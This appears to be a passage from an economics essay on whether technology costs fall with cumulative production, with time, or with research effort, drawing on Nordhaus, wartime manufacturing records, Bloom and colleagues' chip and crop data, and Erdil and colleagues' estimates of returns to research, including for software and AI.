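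Most real cases probably mix the two directions. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns that learning curves cause serious problems when economists build them into models of energy and climate policy. A summary that Nordhaus (2011) wrote for a workshop of the US National Research Council contains the algebra. Let a be the yearly rate at which cost would fall without any learning, and b the true learning exponent. Let z be the rate at which demand would grow if prices stayed the same, and ε the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If prices follow costs and everything grows steadily, then:

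m = a + b·g

g = z + ε·m

The first equation makes cost depend on production, and the second makes production depend on cost. Solving them together gives the exponent that a researcher would observe:

w = m/g = (a + b·z)/(z + ε·a)

Nordhaus assumes an elasticity of 1, underlying demand growth of 4 per cent a year and a cost reduction of 1 per cent a year unrelated to learning. If there is no learning, b is 0 and the formula gives an observed exponent of 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Costs would appear to fall by 13 per cent per doubling even though production has no effect on them. If the true exponent is 0.25, the observed one is 0.4, and a real reduction of 16 per cent per doubling looks like 24 per cent.

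The observed exponent equals the true one only if a is zero. If a is positive and ε times b is less than 1, the observed exponent is too high. With a true exponent of 0.25, ε times b is less than 1 for any elasticity below 4. In practice, a is unlikely to be zero, because it covers everything except learning in the industry itself, including research and inventions borrowed from other industries.

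Comparing technologies does not avoid the problem. Of the 51 technologies, transistors, memory chips and hard disks had the fastest falling costs, and their output also grew faster than that of almost any other. Under Wright's law, the rapid growth in output would explain the falling costs. But rapidly falling prices would also have increased sales, and therefore output.

### Why adding a time trend does not help

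Time and cumulative production rise almost in step, so it is hard to separate their effects in a regression that includes both. Nordhaus's formula included both and forecast badly in the 2013 hindcasts for this reason. Statisticians call the problem multicollinearity. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain that it does not by itself bias the estimates but makes them very imprecise. They mention a study of defects in a car plant in which time and experience had opposite signs in the weekly data, but not in the larger set of daily data.

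Nordhaus met the same difficulty with productivity in American business from 1948 to 2007. When he explained productivity by cumulative output alone, the learning exponent was an ordinary 0.28. When he added a time trend, it rose to 2.15. An exponent that high would fit the record only if the passage of time had itself been lowering productivity by about 7 per cent a year. He also estimated exponents for 34 industries, with and without a time trend, and the two sets of estimates were practically uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.009.

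More data would fix the imprecision, but not the problem that price affects demand. Lafond and colleagues describe a simulation by the economist Peter Thompson in which demand responds to price, while cost depends only on time and on random disturbances that persist from one year to the next. Regressions still indicate an effect of experience, even though production has no influence on cost.

This can happen partly because the disturbances persist. Suppose that good luck keeps an industry's cost below its trend for several years. Customers buy more in those years, so cumulative production rises above its own trend. The data then show unusually high production together with unusually low cost, which looks like ideal evidence that experience lowers cost. A regression with a time trend will attribute the low cost to experience, even though the low cost came first.

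The same doubt applies to the slightly better fit of Wright's law for solar panels. Solar costs did tend to fall faster in years when cumulative production had grown faster. The researchers compare each year's change in cost with the growth in cumulative production up to the end of the previous year, so that year's price cut cannot have caused the growth, although several earlier years of low prices could have.

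Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the link between cost and cumulative output is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but finds too little direct evidence to conclude from it that organisations learn from production. He adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Only one of Wright's three explanations clearly involved learning within the organisation, and the other two were also consistent with ordinary economies of scale.

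### What an equal fit allows

Either law can be used in a forecast that assumes business as usual. If production is likely to keep growing as it has, Moore's law is more convenient, because it needs no separate forecast of production and is almost as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* recommends it for that purpose. The paper recommends Wright's law for policies meant to change production, but only to the extent that production really does lower cost. It stresses that this causal relationship is not well established, although the correlation is.

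The equal fit gives little support to the time-based description either. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, suggest that Moore's law is fundamental in the long run and independent of effort. They rely on earlier work by Magee and others, in which performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Cases where effort departs from exponential growth are the right kind of evidence, but patents measure effort only indirectly, and research can speed up or slow down without a matching change in their number.

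To learn how extra production affects cost, researchers need production to change for reasons unrelated to cost, as it did when wartime governments ordered whatever their armies needed. Without such a case, the solar record is compatible with very different responses to the doubling of growth described above. The cost would fall by 21 per cent a year if experience caused the whole historical decline, by 11 per cent if time caused all of it, and by about 17 per cent if each caused half.

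## Evidence from periods when output and time moved apart

Between 1940 and 1945, American factories greatly increased weapons production and then cut it, in response to the course of the war rather than the price of the weapons. Lafond and colleagues used production records from those years to estimate how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with the passage of time.

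### Orders that followed the fighting

US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold from 1940 to 1942, and the country made roughly two-thirds of the war equipment produced by both sides. Price had little influence on the orders. In 1940 price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board had only three criteria: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed little extra machinery.

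These orders largely broke the loop in which a cheaper product sells more and so gains more experience. In Nordhaus's equations, this amounts to setting the price elasticity ε to zero. Even then, the observed exponent is b + a/z, which is higher than the true exponent b if costs also fall for reasons other than experience. To separate the effect of experience from those other causes, researchers also need output to grow unevenly.

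War orders also met this condition. Suppose a plant has made 1,000 vehicles and builds 100 more in a month. Its experience grows by 10 per cent, and Wright's law with an exponent of 0.32 predicts a 3 per cent fall in cost. If the army wants only 20 vehicles that month, the predicted fall is 0.6 per cent. A time trend predicts the same fall in both cases.

Costs still had some influence on orders. A supplier that performed well could hope for repeat contracts, and where two aircraft could do the same job, the government may have favoured the cheaper one. Lafond and colleagues accept both points but argue that factories were so close to full capacity that the government had little choice.

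### Three sets of wartime records

The most detailed records give monthly labour hours per unit in 152 series: 124 for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly motor vehicles. Another collection gives the unit costs of 523 munitions of all kinds, once early in the war and once late. These costs come from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The remaining records are monthly indices of War Department contract prices, for the department as a whole and for its branches.

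For the munitions and the contracts, the researchers had to estimate how many units American industry had made before the war. They estimated, for example, that it had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they credited each aircraft model with earlier experience equal to about a fifth of its wartime output. Manufacturers built 680 P-61 fighters during the war, so the count for that model starts with 136 hypothetical earlier aircraft.

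The main regression explains the change in cost from one month to the next:

change in log cost = α + β × (change in log experience)

The slope β is the negative of Wright's exponent. The constant α is the time trend, the expected monthly change in cost when experience does not grow. Since each munition has only two recorded costs, the researchers used the change in cost and the number of months between them. The share of progress attributed to time is α divided by the average monthly change in cost.

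| Records | Average monthly fall in log cost | Average monthly growth in log experience | β | α | Share assigned to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.066 | 0.201 | −0.217 | −0.022 | 33% |
| Munitions costs | 0.008 | 0.074 | −0.055 | −0.004 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.008 | 0.035 | −0.106 | −0.004 | 54% |

These figures come from the 2020 working paper. In the article published in 2022, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) repeats the 33 per cent share for labour hours.

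If the estimates are right, neither Moore's law nor Wright's law is correct on its own. If experience had grown twice as fast, labour hours would have fallen 67 per cent faster, munitions costs 40 per cent faster and contract prices 46 per cent faster.

### How firm the shares are

The war only partly separated time from experience. The correlation between them was 0.59 in the munitions records, 0.81 in the labour records and 0.86 in the contract records. Comparable figures from the peacetime chemical industry were all above 0.9. The wartime data are therefore better for distinguishing the effects of time and experience, but the estimates still depend on how the researchers set up the regression.

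The estimated split between production and time depends on the model used, most clearly in the labour records. When the researchers modelled the level of labour hours instead of the monthly change, the time trend shrank to −0.004, about 6 per cent of the average fall and not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the trend grew to −0.036, about 55 per cent of the average fall. In two versions that allowed disturbances to persist from month to month, the trend became positive, meaning that hours would have risen without experience. The coefficient on experience kept its sign and stayed statistically significant in all of these versions. The evidence that production mattered in these factories is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular split between production and time.

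The effect of experience is less certain in the contract records. It is not statistically significant once the regression includes a time trend, and it disappears if each branch of the War Department has its own trend. It also depends on the estimates of pre-war production. If the researchers had overestimated all of them twentyfold, time would account for the entire fall in contract prices. An error that large is unlikely, and they think time's share could not exceed about 70 per cent without implausible changes to their estimates.

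When Lafond and colleagues estimated exponents for individual labour series with and without a time trend, the two sets had a correlation of 0.37, which fell to 0.16 when they allowed for pre-war experience. These correlations are low for two estimates of the same quantity, but the estimates at least resembled each other. This is encouraging compared with Nordhaus's peacetime industries, where adding a time trend produced practically unrelated exponents.

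### Two factories after their peak

Ford began building the M-20, a small armoured car, in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month in September, dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Yet the labour needed to build each car kept falling more or less continuously. Lafond and colleagues take this as evidence that cumulative production matters more than the rate of production. The falling labour requirement also contradicts Goddard's law, which predicts that costs rise when annual output falls.

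The M-20 is less useful for choosing between experience and time, because both kept increasing after September 1943. The shape of the decline in hours helps somewhat. When output drops, the logarithm of cumulative production grows more slowly, so Wright's law predicts that hours will also fall more slowly, whereas Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. On logarithmic axes, Ford's hours lie close to a straight line against cumulative production, as Wright's law predicts. But a new assembly line may also improve quickly at first because its managers correct the obvious mistakes early.

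Boeing's B-17 gave a different result. The labour in each airframe rose by 39 per cent in the last months of 1944, as the company cut production. Mishina looked inside the factory for the cause of the earlier gains and ruled out the most familiar explanations. Boeing had 96 per cent of its wartime plant and equipment in place by the end of 1942. It had designed the factory's production system for 75 aircraft a month, and eventually made 362 a month with the same system. The number of production workers peaked in February 1942, and the new workers were less skilled than the craftsmen they replaced. By early 1944 the factory employed about 16,000 women, most of whom had held a factory job for only a year or two.

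Mishina did find a change in how fast work moved through the building. An aircraft's parts spent an average of 1.48 months there in the last five months of 1942, compared with 0.48 months in 1944. Boeing's superintendent of tooling credited much of this to more interchangeable parts, which reduced the time workers spent correcting poor fits during assembly. This kind of gain depends on a steady flow of work as well as on knowledge, so a factory can easily lose it when orders drop.

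The B-17 case does not show that experience generally stops helping once output falls. Lafond and colleagues found that Mishina's result does not carry over to their wider records, in which monthly output had almost no effect after they accounted for experience and time. Disruption from converting the Seattle factory to the newer bomber may also explain part of the increase.

Mishina also found that the fall in labour per airframe had little correlation with the hours that design engineers and toolmakers logged. This is weak evidence against an effort-based description, because total engineering hours were a poor measure of the effort that went into reducing labour. The engineers spent much of their time on requests from the battlefield, and few of the 1,549 changes they made to the three mass-produced versions of the aircraft were meant to make it easier to build.

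### Plants under pressure

If the government gave more orders to the plants that were improving fastest, the wartime records would still make the effect of experience look larger than it was. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found signs of this in aircraft production, where plants that had accumulated more output by a given month had already been more productive over the previous year. The problem matters most for the labour records of Lafond and colleagues, because most of them cover individual aircraft plants. Their use of monthly changes removes permanent differences between plants, but not the effect of a rapidly improving plant winning extra orders.

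Ilzetzki therefore looked for changes in demand that were unrelated to any one plant's performance. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. He predicted demand for one plant's bombers in a given month from the number of bombers that all the other plants produced. Military strategy determined which types the forces needed. Fighters were in demand early, when the United States was supplying Britain, and orders for transport aircraft rose sharply later, when the Allies were invading Italy and fighting from island to island in the Pacific. A nationwide surge in bomber production is therefore weak evidence of how efficient any one bomber plant was.

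Using this method, Ilzetzki estimates that a 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. The result was similar for a measure of productivity that also counts the factory space in use, so the gain did not come only from giving workers more space and equipment. This is stronger evidence that extra demand caused improvement than the earlier correlations were.

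After the same increase in demand, productivity grew by 60 to 100 per cent more at plants that had started the war with their equipment or workers already heavily used than at other plants. These plants had the most to gain from finding a better method because they could not just add another shift. Ilzetzki gives evidence that they moved from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, passed work to outside suppliers and tried to reduce absenteeism.

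Building more aircraft therefore gave managers a reason to look for improvements, but it did not lower costs automatically. Managers looked harder when they had less spare capacity. Neither law includes this deliberate effort, though cumulative output is a partial proxy for it. The same increase in orders might lower costs much less in an industry with idle factories.

Ilzetzki's estimates cannot show how much progress to attribute to time. He compares plants within the same month, so the estimates exclude anything that raised productivity equally at all of them. He also finds it hard to separate the effects of cumulative and current output, because the two rise together almost exactly after he accounts for past production.

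### Improvement before commercial production

In a 2014 paper that Lafond and colleagues summarise, Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee showed that some technologies improve significantly before anyone sells them. Wright's law cannot explain this progress if experience is measured by commercial output, because cumulative output stays at zero and so never doubles.

This is good evidence that production is not the only source of improvement, but much weaker evidence for a time-based description, because research continued in the meantime. Suppose ten researchers spend ten years on a new material and improve it by 10 per cent every year. Nothing is sold during that time, but the project uses 100 researcher-years. Time and cumulative research have increased together, so the record cannot show which of them mattered. Separating their effects would require projects in which the number of researchers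 changed sharply before the first sale.

The finding also affects how to interpret learning curves after sales begin. Research usually continues after a factory opens, and production can make it more worthwhile, since a firm that makes more units gains more from saving a dollar on each. At the chemical company that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied, costs followed experience most closely for products on which the company had run specific research projects. Some of what looks like learning from production may therefore come from research that production made profitable.

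### Steady progress without exponential patenting

Singh, Triulzi and Magee based their case for Moore's law on earlier work by Magee and others, who found that performance kept improving exponentially in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patents are a fair measure of research, this finding counts against an effort-based law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total number of patents. Under that law, a field that produced the same number of patents every year would improve by a smaller percentage each year.

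A different effort-based law fits the finding perfectly. Suppose that the percentage improvement in each year is proportional to the research done in that year:

yearly fall in log cost = k × (research effort in that year)

Here k is a constant. If research stays at the same level, cost falls exponentially, as under Moore's law. If research doubles, the logarithm of cost falls twice as fast. For example, if cost falls 10 per cent a year with 100 patents a year, it would fall 19 per cent a year with 200. So when patenting is flat and progress is steady, we can't tell whether research effort has no effect on cost or a very strong one.

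Fields where patenting rose or fell abruptly are more informative. If progress continued at the same rate through a large and lasting change in patenting, that would be evidence against the formula above as well. It would not be conclusive, because firms can file more patents when the law changes or competitors file more, without employing any more researchers. A field can also benefit from inventions made elsewhere, which do not appear in its own patent count. For example, better computers can improve the design of aircraft engines in a year when engine makers file no more patents than usual.

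### What a time trend contains

Time does not make anything cheaper by itself. The hours needed to build an aircraft had fallen by 1944 because of what people had done. When a regression attributes a third or half of the progress to time, that share is the combined effect of every influence that the researcher did not measure and that changed at a fairly steady rate. For a wartime factory, these could include research, better machine tools, improvements at suppliers and lessons from other plants. The trend also includes influences that raised costs. American prices rose by about 6 per cent a year in the later part of the war, and Lafond and colleagues did not adjust their munitions costs for this, so the measured trend may understate the technical progress it includes.

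Time trends can change greatly when researchers include an influence that was previously left out. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of new plants by Bahk and Gort, who found that the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed once they included the age of the equipment. The apparent progress over time came largely from newer machines. In a study of renewable energy, Söderholm and Sundqvist included research spending alongside experience and time, and the time trend tended to absorb the effect of the research.

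A small addition to the wartime equation shows why this matters. Suppose that cost depends on the product's own experience, Z, and on the stock of research done elsewhere, R:

log cost = constant − b·log Z − c·log R

If R grows at a steady rate ρ, its logarithm rises by ρ each month, and a researcher who has no record of R will find a time trend of −c·ρ. Suppose outside research caused the whole wartime time trend in labour hours, a fall of 0.022 a month in logarithms. If that research had accumulated twice as fast, the time trend would have been a fall of 0.044 a month, and labour hours would have fallen by 0.088 a month in total instead of 0.066. If experience had also grown twice as fast, labour hours would have fallen by about 0.13 a month, double the original rate. In this example effort causes all of the progress, even though a third of it appears in the regression as a time trend.

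"Exogenous" in "exogenous time trend" therefore means only that the trend comes from outside the production of that product. This meaning is relevant to a government deciding whether to subsidise one kind of solar panel, because buying more panels will do little to speed up research in other industries. But the trend is no longer fixed if research increases in many industries at once, because much of the progress it includes would probably speed up too.

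Some progress might take time however much effort goes into it. A factory takes time to build, some materials need years of testing to show how well they last, and workers need time to learn a new process. More researchers could shorten some of these delays but not remove them. Mishina mentions an older proposal that elapsed time could measure experience as well as output does, because people improve a process by thinking about it whether or not they are producing anything. But this "learning by thinking" is also a form of effort, and it could go faster if more people did it or had more hours for it.

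In the wartime study, Lafond and colleagues could not measure how much of the trend was due to research, because they found no monthly records of research on each product. Military research grew very fast during the war. If it reduced costs, the regression probably attributed part of its effect to time and part to experience, overstating both. The researchers doubt that this drives their results, since military research often aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. The factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs for a few years at a time, so even perfectly separating the effects of time and experience would show how people learned to build those designs, not how long an approach to building aircraft can keep improving.

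## Research effort in place of output

The wartime study measured effort by the number of aircraft, ships and vehicles that factories had already built, but automation would increase the amount of research instead. If AI systems designed better solar cells, for example, they would add research without adding any panels, so Wright's law would predict no change in cost. Testing the argument about automation therefore requires records of research as well as production.

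### When production can stand in for research

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, fitted ordinary learning curves to 221 speciality chemicals made by one large company. They used the company's cost and research records, along with staff accounts, to work out why some products got cheaper so much faster than others. Costs followed output most closely where the company had run specific projects, particularly research on the manufacturing process. Most of that research did not draw on lessons from the production line.

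Cumulative output still predicted costs, because products that had sold well were likely to keep selling well, which made research on them more worthwhile. A $1 million project that would save $2 on every kilogram of a chemical is worth doing if the company expects to sell another 600,000 kilograms, but not if it expects to sell 300,000. Past output therefore helped determine which products the company researched, and that research lowered their costs. The study covers a single company, but it shows how a learning curve can fit the data well even when little of the learning comes from production.

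Output is an adequate substitute for research as long as the two keep a fixed relationship. For example, if cumulative research grows at half the yearly rate of cumulative production, a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling of production is also a 36 per cent fall per doubling of research. This is Sahal's identity with research in place of time. The relationship breaks down when one changes without the other. A large order that nobody expects to be repeated raises output but gives a firm little reason to do research. Automating research could multiply the amount done on a product long before its sales rise.

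Some economists therefore put both quantities into one formula, the two-factor learning curve:

log cost = constant − b·log x − c·log R

Here x is cumulative production and R is the accumulated research on the technology. If the exponents are b = 0.15 for production and c = 0.2 for research, doubling production alone cuts the cost by 10 per cent, and doubling research alone cuts it by 13 per cent. If x and R have always grown at the same rate, anyone who fits an ordinary learning curve will find an exponent of 0.35, or a 22 per cent fall in cost per doubling of production, and will attribute the whole fall to production.

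Estimating b and c from real data is hard because production and research usually rise together, just as time and output do. The formula also treats production and research as independent, but at the chemical company expected sales determined which research was worth doing. In such a company, a lasting increase in demand would lower costs by more than b implies, because it would also lead to more research.

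### An equation for research

An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 leaves production out altogether. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data:

growth rate of A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of components on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn. S is the research effort in a given year, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research can be divided among people working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvement becomes as the technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of the technology halves the percentage by which the same effort improves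 it each year.

Both the time-based and the effort-based descriptions are special cases of this equation. If λ and β are both zero, A grows by a constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law. If λ is 1 and β is zero, the yearly improvement is proportional to that year's research, which could explain steady progress with flat patenting. If λ is zero, S^λ equals 1 however many researchers there are, so A depends only on the date, whatever the value of β. Given good records of research, we can therefore test whether effort matters at all by testing whether λ differs from zero.

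To find the level of technology after many years, one can multiply both sides of the equation by A^β. The left side then becomes the rate of change of A^β divided by β, so:

rate of change of A^β = β·θ·S^λ

Adding this up over the years gives:

A^β = A₀^β + β·θ·X

A₀ is the starting level, and X is the running total of S^λ. If λ is above zero, the date matters only through X, so two research programmes that start at the same level and reach the same X will have equally good technology, even if one took ten years and the other fifty. Once X is large enough for the starting level to matter little, A is proportional to X^(1/β) and, unlike an S-curve, has no ceiling. If cost is inversely proportional to A, this is Wright's law with research in place of units produced and an exponent of 1/β.

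When λ is below 1, X depends on how researcher-years are spread over time as well as on their total. With λ at 0.5, a thousand people working for four years add about 126 to X, while four thousand people working for one year add about 63, although both groups put in 4,000 researcher-years.

Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that a laboratory of constant size starts by improving its technology by 10 per cent a year. The first doubling takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty. Each doubling takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before, and the number of units needed grows in the same way under Wright's law. With twice the staff, the three doublings would take five, ten and twenty years.

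Now suppose that the staff grows at a steady rate g. S^λ then grows at the rate λ·g, and the yearly percentage improvement is constant only if A^β grows equally fast. Progress therefore settles at this rate:

growth rate of A = λ·g/β

If λ and β are both 1, a laboratory that expands by 7 per cent a year will eventually improve its technology by 7 per cent a year for as long as it keeps expanding. A plot of its progress over time would look like Moore's law, although rising effort causes all of the progress.

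### What steady growth cannot reveal

The returns parameter, r, is the ratio λ/β. It is the number of times the technology level doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles. The technology's steady growth rate is r times g, the growth rate of effort, so the simplest way to estimate r is to divide the technology's growth rate by g.

λ and β are much harder to estimate separately. If effort and technology both grow exponentially, values of 1 and 0.2 fit the record exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.1, because r is 5 in both cases. But if research effort quadrupled overnight, X would grow four times as fast if λ is 1 and only twice as fast if λ is 0.5. The argument about shorter paradigms therefore depends on λ, but a long record of steady growth can only be used to estimate r.

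### Chips and corn

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research behind Moore's law for computer chips. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide and adjusted it for research on other products. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues (2020) report the same 18-fold rise in the published article.

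Throughout this period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. By 2014 each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to that rate as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues take λ to be 1, which gives a β of 6.8/35, or about 0.2. The resulting r is about 5, meaning that each doubling of research went with about five doublings of the number of transistors.

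Bloom and colleagues calculate a β of 0.2 for chips, the lowest positive value among their cases, yet the productivity of chip researchers fell quickly. They explain that research on chips grew faster than research elsewhere, and so reached the harder improvements sooner. The value of r also depends on how progress is measured. Halving the width of a transistor fits four times as many into the same area, so measuring width instead of the number of transistors on a chip would halve the growth rate and give an r of about 2.5 for the same history.

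The chip study does not test whether research caused the progress. Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate of 35 per cent and compare it with the growth of research, so they would get the same result even if λ were zero and the extra researchers had achieved nothing. It is implausible that they achieved nothing, because chip firms often treated the next doubling as a target for research, but such targets also mean that the schedule of doublings may have determined how much research firms did.

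The study estimates a very different β for corn, 7.2. Research on better seed in the United States rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the yearly growth in yields fell by more than half. If λ is 1, doubling all the research ever done on corn seed would raise yields by only about 10 per cent. An effort-based description can therefore be correct for both chips and corn but imply very different gains from extra research.

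Medical research does not fit a constant β. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved through falling cancer mortality with the number of publications on cancer. The years saved per publication increased from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. If β is positive, the equation only allows research productivity to fall as the technology improves, so it can fail to describe the early part of a paradigm, when discoveries may make later ones easier.

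### Chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues found a better test of λ in Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers propose changes, and a network of computers plays test games to check whether each change helps. The researchers measured progress by how much less computing time the engine needed to play at a given strength, and effort by the number of tests completed each day. The number of tests did not rise in step with the engine's efficiency, so the researchers could estimate the two exponents separately.

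They found a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08), a β of 0.48 (0.07) and an r of 0.83 (0.15). Doubling the number of tests would therefore speed up progress by about 31 per cent. They could reject a λ of zero (p = 0.004). They also fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the observations, once with effort and once without it, and compared how well the two versions predicted the rest. The version with effort gave the later observations about 16 times the probability that the other version did, which they call only a slight advantage.

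This is direct evidence for an effort-based description, but it has two weaknesses. Developers may run more tests when they expect rapid progress, so the tests could partly be a result of the progress. Tests also use computing time, so the estimated λ may not apply to the number of people.

The simple ratio of growth rates can also mislead, as Stockfish shows. The engine's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Under the fitted equation, that growth in tests would sustain progress of only about 19 per cent a year. The ratio works when progress has settled at its long-run rate, but Stockfish was still improving much faster than that, with a sudden jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The ratio is more reliable for chips because they have had four decades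 of steady growth.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on each subject, then combined the rate of progress and the effort with broad initial assumptions about the exponents.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 per cent interval | Simple ratio |
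|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The intervals are wide, but they understate the uncertainty because they depend on the equation being correct and on the number of authors being a good measure of effort. A single rate of progress isn't enough to test either assumption. The rate for SAT solvers is especially rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a study's finding that software progress was at least as important as hardware progress.

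The research institute Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, summarizes this work in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* It explains that if AI systems did all the research on their own efficiency with a fixed amount of hardware, progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate, which is slightly below 1, and considers the evidence inconclusive. It also warns that some past software progress may have depended on better hardware.

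### A weak test for the whole economy

Erdil and colleagues also applied the equation to American data from 1948 to 2014. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year, while research effort grew by 5.2 per cent. They estimated r at about 0.25, close to the ratio of the two growth rates, 0.27.

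The same data could not show that research had any effect. The estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and the test of whether λ is zero gave a p-value of 0.13. Research and productivity were so closely correlated (0.974) that the 67 years of data had only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues had already criticised the original study in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, partly for how it measured research. Erdil and colleagues think their weak result strengthens this criticism. The result does not support a time-based description, however, because with so little independent variation, the test would probably have missed a substantial effect of research.

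### How the count changes the answer

When effort grows steadily, the estimate of r depends on how fast the count of researchers grows. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of counting chip research. The last column of the table shows the 35 per cent growth rate of chip density divided by the growth rate of each count.

| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
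| Each firm's spending, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| All spending by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Research effort rises in every version, but r varies almost threefold. The Intel figure is the least useful, because Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and many other firms were improving chips at the time. Narrow counts often rise fast because they start from almost nothing. The patent-weighted count probably leaves out relevant research in later years, because the share of Intel's patents classed as semiconductors fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010, although Intel was still a chip maker.

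For cotton, whether research productivity rose or fell depends on which research is counted. Research on better seed rose about 11-fold between 1969 and 2009, and its productivity fell. When Bloom and colleagues added research on protecting crops from weeds and pests, the total rose only 1.7-fold, and research productivity increased by 1.3 per cent a year. Crop protection also raises yields, so neither count is obviously wrong.

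Geography matters for a similar reason, because farmers can benefit from research done abroad. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) gives one set of estimates for American agriculture in which β is 1.6 with American research and 2.7 with worldwide research, though the periods differ slightly. With λ at 1, these values imply an r of about 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

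Comparing different years requires converting spending into effort. Suppose a laboratory's budget grows from $10 million to $100 million while the cost of a researcher rises from $10,000 to $50,000 and consumer prices triple. Spending has risen tenfold in cash and 3.3-fold in constant prices, but the laboratory can hire only twice as many people. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by wages. An advantage of their method is that less able researchers count for less if they earn less.

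The wage series may understate how much the pay of equally able people rose, because the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. To correct for this, Bloom and colleagues add a percentage point to annual wage growth in their online appendix. The estimated growth of chip research then falls to 5.8 per cent a year, so the total rise is about 12-fold instead of 18-fold and r is about 6. Using national income per person in place of wages gives a similar result. Neither correction fully accounts for a sudden surge in funding, which may raise the pay of scarce specialists more than it increases their number.

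Headcounts avoid the problem of wages but count every researcher equally and ignore equipment. For technologies without good spending records, analysts may have to count publications, as Bloom and colleagues did for cancer. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved per publication fell by a factor of 1.2 when they counted all papers on cancer, and by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only papers on clinical trials.

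### Other fields and earlier years

Some of the research that improved chips was done outside chip firms, in fields such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that this outside help would make chip researchers look more productive, so it cannot explain why their productivity fell unless it was greater at the start of the period. This reasonably supports the downward trend, but not the size of r. If steadily growing research in other fields caused a third of the progress, r for a doubling of chip research alone would be about 3.4 instead of 5.1. The higher figure would be the better guide if research increased in all the relevant fields at once.

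Some technologies draw on fields so varied that the research effort behind them can't be counted. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the price of light, which has a long and famous record. They gave up because they did not know how to build one research series for all the inventions that affected the price, including electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes.

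Research done before a record starts also causes difficulty. If the chip data missed half of the research in 1971 but none in 2014, the true rise in research would be 9-fold, and r would be about 6.8. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this error by including early firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

Even a complete record leaves out the research done before its first year. If effort had always grown at a steady rate and λ is 1, the share of all research that came before the record is 1 divided by the factor by which effort rose during it. Effort on chips rose 18-fold, so the share is about 6 per cent. The broader count of wheat research only doubled between 1969 and 2009, so half of all the research up to 2009 would have come before 1969, and any estimate of the total would depend heavily on what is assumed about those years.

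Such errors affect the estimate of a paradigm's lifetime effort more than the estimate of r. A count that always misses half the researchers still gives the correct growth rate, and therefore the correct r, but it halves the estimate of lifetime effort.

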